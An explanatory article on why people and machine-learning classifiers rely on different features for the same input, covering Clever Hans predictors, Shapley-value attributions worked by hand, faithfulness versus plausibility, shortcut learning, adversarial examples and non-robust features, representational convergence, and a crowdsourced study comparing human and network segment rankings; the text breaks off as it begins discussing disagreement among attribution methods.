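# Why people and machine-learning models read the same data differently, and what follows for explanations

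## What it means for a person and a model to read the same example differently

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, which means that engineers fit the rules to a large collection of examples labelled by people rather than writing them by hand. Such a model can give a photograph the same label a person would while relying on different parts of the photograph. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human-computer interaction measure this difference and study what people come to believe about a model after someone explains one of its decisions to them.

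One photograph in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images used to compare classifiers, shows a horse and rider, with a source credit in the bottom left corner. A person calls it a picture of a horse because there is a horse in it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that also labelled it "horse". One was a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, and its answer depended on the horse and rider. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches, and its answer depended mainly on the source credit. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection have a credit like this.

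The researchers checked this by editing pictures. When they cut out the text tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled the picture "horse", while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". The horse's outline and the text tag are both features, meaning properties of an input that a person or model can use to decide, whether or not people have a word for them.

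### Agreement on answers, features and concepts

The person and both classifiers give the same answer, but the person relies on the same features as the neural network and not on those the Fisher vector classifier uses. This is partly an assumption, since Lapuschkin and colleagues did not ask anybody which features they had used. Nobody is likely to dispute it for a horse in a field, but somebody would have to check it for a chest X-ray. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019), a crowdsourcing study of such differences, uses "dissonance" to mean the gap between what people and a model rely on, or understand, in the same example.

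People and models can also organise concepts differently. A person treats a horse as more like a zebra than like a lorry, and can group it narrowly with other horses or broadly with all animals. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes human conceptual knowledge as a hierarchy that runs from fine distinctions to coarse ones. The counterpart in a model is its representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input on the way to an answer. The model treats two pictures as similar if their lists are similar. A classifier could rely on the animal's outline in every horse picture and still produce lists that put horses nearer to riding hurdles than to zebras. It would then give the same answer as people and use the same features, but organise the concepts differently.

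When a person and a model give the same answer, that is only weak evidence that they reached it the same way. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which work through a list in very different ways but return the same sorted list. If the answers differ, the person and the model must differ either in how they represent the example or in how they turn that representation into an answer.

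Dissonance can also occur when the model is right. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining models that take both images and text, includes a case where the model correctly answered a question about a sports scene. The explanation highlighted the surface and lines of the court, while people attend to the players. Court lines are good evidence of which sport is being played, whereas a source tag is a bad feature because it is good evidence of horses only within one collection of photographs.

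### Why accuracy does not show which features a classifier uses

AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, set out the standard training procedure. The network has one output number for each category, and its answer is the category with the largest number. A training program feeds it a labelled example and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct label. The program then shifts each of the network's internal parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters, J for the loss and η for a small step size, one update is

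θ′ = θ − η · ∂J/∂θ

and training consists of a great many such updates. The loss depends on the outputs and the label. It does not depend on where in the picture the evidence came from. If a tag and an animal regularly occur together, parameters that respond to the tag lower the loss, and so do parameters that respond to the animal. The Fisher vector classifier learns by a different procedure, but that procedure also has only pictures and labels to work with.

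Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on the tag, because the test pictures come from the same collection and carry the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out more generally that test sets often share the accidental regularities of the training data, so high scores overstate how well the model will do elsewhere.

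The Fisher vector classifier and the network scored almost the same on horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60 (average precision runs to 100 and measures how well a classifier ranks the true horse pictures above the rest). Over all twenty categories the network was plainly better, at 72.12 against 59.99, but the horse scores gave no reason to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and this went unnoticed for almost a decade. The tag cannot account for the whole score, since most horse pictures don't have one. Many of the untagged pictures come from riding competitions, and there the classifier relied on hurdles and similar surroundings.

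Newer models can have the same problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images paired with text. They traced the similarity CLIP computed between two pictures of garbage trucks to a text logo in the corner of each.

### Attributions, saliency maps and a Shapley value by hand

To find out which features a model used, researchers often compute an attribution, which gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over an image. Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps by distributing the output number backwards through the model, layer by layer, until every pixel had a share. The shares add up to the output.

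Many other methods remove parts of the input and record how the output changes; *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings 26 of them into one framework. Among the best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. For images, the parts are usually segments (also called superpixels), which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that the method treats as one unit.

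Suppose the horse photograph has just two segments, the animal and the tag. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern of the real case. Each is the classifier's output for "horse", from 0 to 1.

| Segments present | Tag-reliant classifier | Animal-reliant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Animal only | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Tag only | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

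A segment's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the classifier's output when the segments are added one at a time, in each possible order. For the tag-reliant classifier, adding the tag first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50, and adding it after the animal raises the output from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. The tag's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.60. Adding the animal raises the output by 0.10 when it goes in first (0.10 to 0.20) and by 0.30 when it goes in second (0.60 to 0.90), so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the output for the empty picture (0.10) and the output for the full picture (0.90).

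The same steps give the animal 0.80 and the tag 0 for the animal-reliant classifier. Both classifiers output 0.90 on the full photograph, so we can distinguish them by their attributions but not by that output alone.

With n segments the value of segment i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of segments that leaves out i, |S| is the number of segments in the set, and f(S) is the output when only those segments are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the segments in S come before i. For two segments it is one half each time, which is why a plain average worked above. The number of combinations doubles with every extra segment and passes a billion at thirty, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample.

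Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output, an absent part must score zero, and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that part's score must not fall. The proof assumes a way of representing a missing part, and the choice can change the scores. A classifier cannot accept a photograph with a hole in it, so something has to fill the hole. LIME, an earlier attribution method, uses the average colour of the neighbouring pixels, while SHAP in principle averages the model's output over what might plausibly have been there. Suppose one way of filling in the animal leaves a faint outline, which raises the "tag only" output from 0.60 to 0.70. The tag's score then rises to 0.65 and the animal's falls to 0.15, even though the classifier has not changed.

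In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) raise the more basic concern that most models do not compute their answers from a score per feature. A method that estimates these scores by querying the model from outside may therefore be estimating something that does not exist inside it. When features occur together, several different sets of scores can fit the model's behaviour equally well.

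### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous because a judge who consults a program's prediction of reoffending, for example, may mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "correctness", and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, define plausibility more narrowly, as agreement between an explanation and human annotations.

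The horse photograph shows how plausibility and faithfulness differ. A saliency map that highlights the animal is plausible but unfaithful if it is meant to explain the tag-reliant classifier. A map that highlights the corner text is faithful to that classifier, but someone who expects a horse classifier to respond to horses may well think the mapping software is faulty. For the animal-reliant classifier, a map identical to the first would be both faithful and plausible, so a reader can't tell from the map alone which classifier it belongs to.

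This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. One alternative is to erase the parts of the input that score highest and see whether the output falls. In the invented example, erasing the tag lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.20, while erasing the animal lowers it only to 0.60, so only the map that marks the tag passes. Erasure again raises the problem of what to put in place of the erased part. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

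An explanation can also help people make better decisions without helping them understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted words, and would do better at their task without knowing how the model works.

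### Two gaps

The first gap is the difference between what the person uses in the data and what the model uses. The tag is an example of this gap, which exists whether or not anybody asks for an explanation.

The second lies between the explanation and its reader. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses the term "explanatory scope" for the conclusions that an explanation can support, and studies what happens when readers go beyond it. In one of its examples, a reader sees that a feature counted against a prediction and wrongly infers that increasing it would improve the outcome.

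Readers can misinterpret the Shapley values above in similar ways. Removing the tag would lower the output by 0.70, not the 0.60 a reader might infer from its score, because the score also averages in a case where the animal was missing. The score concerns one photograph, so it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the tag for horses in general, and most horse pictures have no tag. Nor does it show that adding a tag would make the classifier label a car as a horse. The real classifier does make that mistake, but the researchers had to paste a tag onto a car to find out.

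Saliency maps also have a limited scope, and it is easy to read more into them than they show. In an example from AlRegib and Prabhushankar, a map over a photograph of a spoonbill marks the bird's head and body, but the viewer has to supply the idea that the flat bill and the pink, round body matter. The question a map is meant to answer can also be unclear. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" and finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for.

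Closing one gap does not close the other. A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful map, or interpret an unfaithful map correctly and still form a false belief about the model.

### What each kind of study can observe

Theoretical work can show which features training can produce, or what a reader would infer under stated assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether a given model or reader behaves that way.

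In marking studies, people mark the parts of an image or text that matter, and researchers compare the marks with an attribution for the same parts. The comparison is direct, but it depends on people knowing what they use and on the attribution being faithful. Altering the input avoids both problems, because if cutting out the tag changes the answer, the tag mattered. However, this method tests only the features that somebody thought to alter. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) also caution that a feature that is enough for a model to do a task need not be the one people use, and that a difference in performance may come from unequal conditions, such as how long people saw the picture.

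Comparing the mistakes people and models make does not require attribution. Observers who fail on different pictures must differ internally, but the failures alone do not identify the feature responsible. Similarity judgements, such as picking the odd one out of three pictures, provide evidence about how a person and a model each organise concepts. Medical studies apply several of these methods to scans, where the human readers are specialists and stray text can have the same role as the source tag.

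All of that concerns the first gap. Researchers can observe the second only by giving people an explanation and testing what they take from it. They can ask people which conclusions follow, or have them predict the model's output (forward simulation).

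## Why training can lead a model to features people do not use

Both horse classifiers had learned rules that fitted their training pictures, but many other rules would have fitted too. Suppose pictures differ only in whether they contain a horse, a text tag and a riding hurdle, which makes eight possible kinds of picture. Suppose also that the training collection contains only pictures with all three, labelled "horse", and pictures with none, labelled "not horse". A rule that fits this collection must label those two kinds correctly, but it can give either answer for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit perfectly. One of these rules labels a picture "horse" if it contains a horse, and another does so if it contains a tag.

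Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. If pictures vary in k yes-or-no properties and the training set includes m of the 2ᵏ possible kinds, then 2^(2ᵏ − m) rules fit it perfectly. Adding pictures of a horse with neither tag nor hurdle would rule out the tag rule and halve the total to 32. But twenty properties make over a million kinds of picture, and a collection from one source will miss most of them.

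Neural networks can express a huge range of such rules. *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which networks learned to reproduce random labels, and others in which researchers made networks almost arbitrarily sensitive to a single pixel without changing their test performance.

Something besides the data must therefore determine which rule a learner adopts. People bring years of experience with solid, moving objects, and they use their eyes for much more than naming things. A network starts from random parameters, and its design and update procedure make some rules easier to reach than others. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that standard training favours simple boundaries between categories. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a tendency to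 learn easy features instead of those that make up the object. Features that are easy to learn through the update procedure may not seem sensible to a person. Counting the rules proves that the data are not enough to determine the human one, but finding out which rule a network learned requires testing it after training.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works on the training pictures, and on test pictures like them, but fails when conditions change. For example, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

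Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many known failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, attributed poor performance in new settings and bias towards majority groups to shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues also pointed to similar behaviour in animals and students, so shortcuts may be common to all learners, although a person and a network can still take different ones.

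### Features that a tiny change can reverse

Grass and text tags are at least visible. More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could make a network mislabel almost any picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference that mattered. The result is an adversarial example. To make one, a program uses the same kind of calculation as in training but adjusts the picture and leaves the network's parameters alone. With x for the picture, t for the wrong label the attacker wants, L for the loss measured against that label and α for a small step size, one step is

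x′ = x − α · ∂L(x, t)/∂x

The program repeats the step while keeping every pixel within a small distance ε of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common choice for ε is 8.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Many researchers had treated these examples as faults in the network. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that ears and a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

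Their formal account treats a feature f as a function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

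E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

Suppose half the pictures show horses (y = +1) and each picture is described by two numbers. The first is the strength of an outline, which is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of pictures. The second is the strength of a faint pixel pattern, which is +0.05 or −0.05 and has the same sign as the label in 95%. Multiplying the pattern's strength by 20 puts both features on the same scale. The outline's usefulness is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the pattern's is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

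If an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.1, the worst shift lowers the outline's score by 0.1 and the pattern's score by 20 × 0.1 = 2, which turns the pattern's positive correlation negative.

| | Outline | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature | 90% | 95% |
| Its accuracy after the worst change | 90% | 0% |

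Ordinary training weights features only by how well they predict the label, so it gives the faint pattern more weight than the outline. In adversarial training, a program alters the training pictures in the most damaging way and computes the loss on the altered versions, so relying on the pattern increases the loss.

All of this follows from the definitions. Researchers need experiments to find out whether real photographs contain such patterns and whether networks learn them. They also need to test people to find out whether the set Δ, which limits the size of a change, is a good stand-in for what people overlook.

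### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues looked for these features in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, and in a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. They trained an ordinary network. Then they took each training picture, chose a target label, altered the picture slightly until the network gave that label, and saved the altered picture with that label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with a picture that plainly shows a horse labelled "ship", for example. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

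One version used random target labels, so the new network could learn almost nothing about a picture's label from what people see in it. The other used a fixed scheme, which might label every horse a "ship". Anyone who learned from that second collection by looking at the animals would give wrong answers on the normal test.

| Training collection | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
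| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. These image classifiers are old and their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment is still the clearest evidence that a pattern people overlook can be enough to classify new photographs. The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence because the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still classified many test pictures correctly.

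If a classifier relies on a faint pattern, a faithful saliency map may look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on such patterns, so they think the remedy has to start with training.

### Whether the features are real

Some replies questioned the experiment itself. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the small alterations could carry some ordinary, visible evidence for the target label into the random-target collection. The fixed-target collection controls for this because its visible evidence points away from the right answer.

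Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used unaltered pictures. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with the wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace's explanation was that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and argued that it supports their own view. If the first network associates a green background with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network can learn the same association. The second network would fail the test unless the features it learned this way also worked on new pictures.

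Nakkiran (2019) raised a more damaging objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with pictures altered in this way, the new network scored 2.5% on the normal test, compared with 23.7% using ordinary adversarial examples. It had learned the labels a person would have learned from the same pictures. So some adversarial examples exploit accidents of a single network rather than patterns in the data.

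Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. His pictures were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even after very large changes to the pictures. But a network trained until it also reproduced the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, a tenth of the maximum pixel noise. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

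Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each type is by checking whether an alteration also changed the output of four other networks with the same design and training. Among the smallest successful alterations, a large share were accidents of one network. Above a certain size, most used features that the networks had in common. After a flip, crop or slight rotation of the picture, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time, while those built to fool a single network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time.

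Even a feature that several networks share could result from how researchers train them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained on labelled pictures and tested whether other training methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, could learn from them. They divided each method's accuracy with the extracted features by its accuracy with normal pictures, and took the worst result across four methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features capture anything essential about horses or ships, but a classifier trained on labels still uses them, which is enough to create dissonance.

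### How far tiny changes also affect people

Early studies of people used adversarial images with obvious alterations or artificial patterns. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. They found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers.

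In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. A program had altered one version to make networks more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck. The photograph showed neither. People were asked in some trials which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. They tended to pick the version altered toward the category they were asked about. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture cannot explain this result, because the pair was the same for both questions.

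The effect was small. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose as the networks would on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the changes did so on 85.3%. People seem to register some of the same patterns but give them very little weight compared with the visible object. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people learn in richer surroundings and use vision for many purposes. People and networks therefore differ here largely in degree, and it is too strong to say that people cannot perceive non-robust features.

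### Newer explanations of adversarial examples

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Usually only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the "cat" feature rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, even though each change is small.

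Gorton and Lewis tested the link between adversarial vulnerability and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. They used toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

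If superposition is the main cause, a network might rely on much the same features as a person, such as ears and fur, and make mistakes because unrelated pixel changes activate them. Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that the network relies on additional features. Both explanations can be true, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects them in the same kind of toy network. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 faint. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 faint features at every setting he tried, including two where ordinary training kept all 100. However, he had defined "non-robust" as faint and made the strong features thirty times larger than the faint ones, so the result may not apply to photographs, where nobody knows the full list of features.

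One geometric explanation starts from the set of all images that a network would confidently assign to a category. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated how many independent directions this set extends in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. For a standard network, the set for each category extended in about 3,060 of them, while natural photographs of one category varied in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to every image, so a small change to any image is enough to reach it. Most images in the set look like noise to people.

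Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions, but even the most resistant network's set had about 250, compared with 10 for photographs by the same measure. The figure for photographs is only an indirect estimate for human concepts, because it does not come from asking people which images they would accept. Most people would still call a cat a cat under faint random noise, so the human set must be larger than the set of natural photographs.

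*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds evidence that image size affects how easily a classifier is fooled. On one collection, the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study leaves open whether the root cause is the geometry of large inputs, the structure of real images or the networks.

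### Do models converge as they grow?

These differences might eventually disappear as models grow, if models had to capture the real structure of the world to keep improving. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain.

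Convergence among models would bring them closer to people only if people's representations approach the same model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats that as a separate prediction and tests it against brain activity. The separate test matters because independently trained networks can converge on features that people barely use. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues found that this happened more with network designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures.

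The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. A local measure counts how many of a picture's nearest neighbours are the same in two models. A global measure compares the similarities among all the pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can score higher on such measures by chance. For unrelated models, global scores rise with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

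To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's pictures so that they no longer matched the other's, recomputed the score many times, and counted only agreement beyond what shuffling produced. The global trend towards convergence largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for picking the best layers can remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. The local agreement has held up better than the global claim, but models agreeing that two pictures are similar does not show which features they used to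 group them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to the philosophical step from convergence to a single underlying reality, since models could share a statistical summary of similar data without approaching such a reality.

Some of the similarity among language models does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, whose parameters were random, were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common global measure of similarity). The trained models were similar mostly in how they processed the input before reaching a decision, and the similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

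## Studies that ask people to mark what matters in an image or text

A model can represent pictures much as people do while relying on different parts of them. Marking studies compare those parts directly by checking people's marks against the model's attributions, but there are reasons to doubt both.

### Fifty segments in order of importance

For their study of dissonance, Zhang and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. They picked 50 categories that were familiar, had a single meaning and were not subtypes of one another. From each category they took six photographs that three networks (VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2) all classified correctly. They then divided each of the 300 photographs into 50 segments.

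In the first task, 68 crowd workers saw photographs with their labels and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The instructions encouraged them to include the surroundings if these helped. Five workers marked each photograph, and a statistical model combined their rankings into one human ranking. SHAP, which estimates each segment's Shapley value, was used to rank the segments for each network.

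In the second task, 309 other workers had to guess the object. Segments appeared one at a time, either in the human order or in one of the network orders, and workers could guess up to three times after each new segment. After 25 segments, the whole photograph appeared for a last round of guesses. Whoever needed the fewest segments earned a small bonus.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a network's five highest-scoring segments in a horse photograph are, in order, the horse's body, its head, a text tag, the rider and a hurdle. People ranked the head first, then the body, the rider and the hurdle, and nobody marked the tag.

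Precision at 5 is the share of the network's top five that people also marked. Here it is 4/5 = 0.8. The order of the top five does not affect it.

Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair and ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Five segments make ten pairs. With the unmarked tag ranked last for people, the two orders agree on seven pairs and disagree on three (head and body, rider and tag, hurdle and tag), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

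The study used a weighted version, in which disagreements near the top of the list matter more. In one common scheme, a pair in positions r and s of the human order has the weight 1/r + 1/s. Swapping the head and body then counts for 1.5, while swapping the rider and tag counts for 0.53 and the hurdle and tag for 0.45. All ten weights add up to 9.13. The three disagreements make up 2.48 of that and the agreements 6.65, so

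τ = (6.65 − 2.48) / 9.13 ≈ 0.46

If the network had ranked the same five segments in reverse, precision would still be 0.8 but tau would be −0.46.

Neither measure uses the segments' locations. If people mark a horse's ear and the network's score falls on the forehead beside it, both measures treat this as a miss. Earth mover's distance treats the importance scores as heaps of earth on the picture. It is the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Moving everything from the ear to the forehead takes little work, so the earth mover's distance is small.

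### What the marks and the guesses showed

The agreement scores below are for the easier photographs. The counts of recognised photographs cover all 300.

| Order | Precision at 5 | Weighted tau | Earth mover's distance | Recognised within five segments | Recognised in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | – | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet | 0.87 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 62 | 222 |
| Inception | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 21 | 236 |
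| VGG | 0.43 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 16 | 244 |

People also marked most of the top five segments for Inception and Inception-ResNet. VGG scored close to chance. People marked about 18 of the 50 segments on average, so five segments picked at random would score about 0.36.

Inception matched people's marks as well as Inception-ResNet did, but guessers recognised only a third as many photographs from Inception's first five segments. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people marked the clothing, while the networks' top segments also included faces and hands, which help a guesser see that the cloth is clothing. Surroundings did not always help. For a boathouse, people marked the building and the networks ranked sky, river and grass highly, but guessers did better with the human order.

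Zhang and colleagues concluded that people are not always better than networks at selecting the segments that identify an object. The guessing task supports a narrower claim, that people's marks are not always the best hints for somebody else. The people who marked the images had not been asked to give hints. They already knew the label and tended to click the whole object before anything around it. An order of segments that helps someone guess the object does not necessarily show what people or networks themselves rely on.

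VGG's high total may also come from how the researchers ordered the segments. SHAP scored nearly all segments for VGG but fewer for the other two networks. The researchers put unscored segments in random order, along with segments that no worker had clicked. Guessers who needed many segments could therefore have been seeing randomly ordered ones in every ordering except VGG's.

The study also defined "explicit dissonance" from the guessing results. With m for the median number of segments that guessers needed for photograph i, N for the number of photographs and Z for a scaling constant, the score for orders j and k is

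d(j, k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| / Z

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the score does not show whether a network's order is better or worse than the human order. If guessers need 10 segments in the human order, a network order that takes 5 and one that takes 15 get the same score. Inception-ResNet had the highest explicit dissonance (0.221, against 0.209 for Inception and 0.207 for VGG), but guessers needed fewer segments with its order than with the human order on 130 photographs and more on 98. For Inception and VGG, the human order was better more often than the network's.

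The claim that more human-like networks generalise better to new pictures rests on three networks. Three networks can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six. The paper also gives conflicting accuracies. Its results table has Inception at 80% and Inception-ResNet at 79%, in line with their similarity to people, but its description of the networks has them at 78.8% and 82.2%, which reverses the order. VGG's tau is also inconsistent, since it is negative in the text but 0.01 for easy photographs and 0.00 for difficult ones in the table. This matters less, because all of these values mean that VGG's order was almost unrelated to people's.

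### Whether people know what they use

People recognise a kimono in a fraction of a second with little conscious thought, but the workers ranked segments by importance slowly and deliberately, with the answer in front of them. They may have been working out which parts make something a kimono instead of recalling what made them see one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that people may use more context than they report. If so, a network that relies on faces and hands would seem less similar to people than it is.

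Researchers can check this kind of self-report by showing only the marked parts to someone else. If that person recognises the object, the marked parts were sufficient for recognition, but the person who marked them may have used something else. Marks are better evidence of what people believe matters than of what they used, so researchers also use drawings of important regions to predict what readers will infer from an explanation.

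### Attribution methods that disagree

The network's side of the comparison is uncertain too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on the same models.

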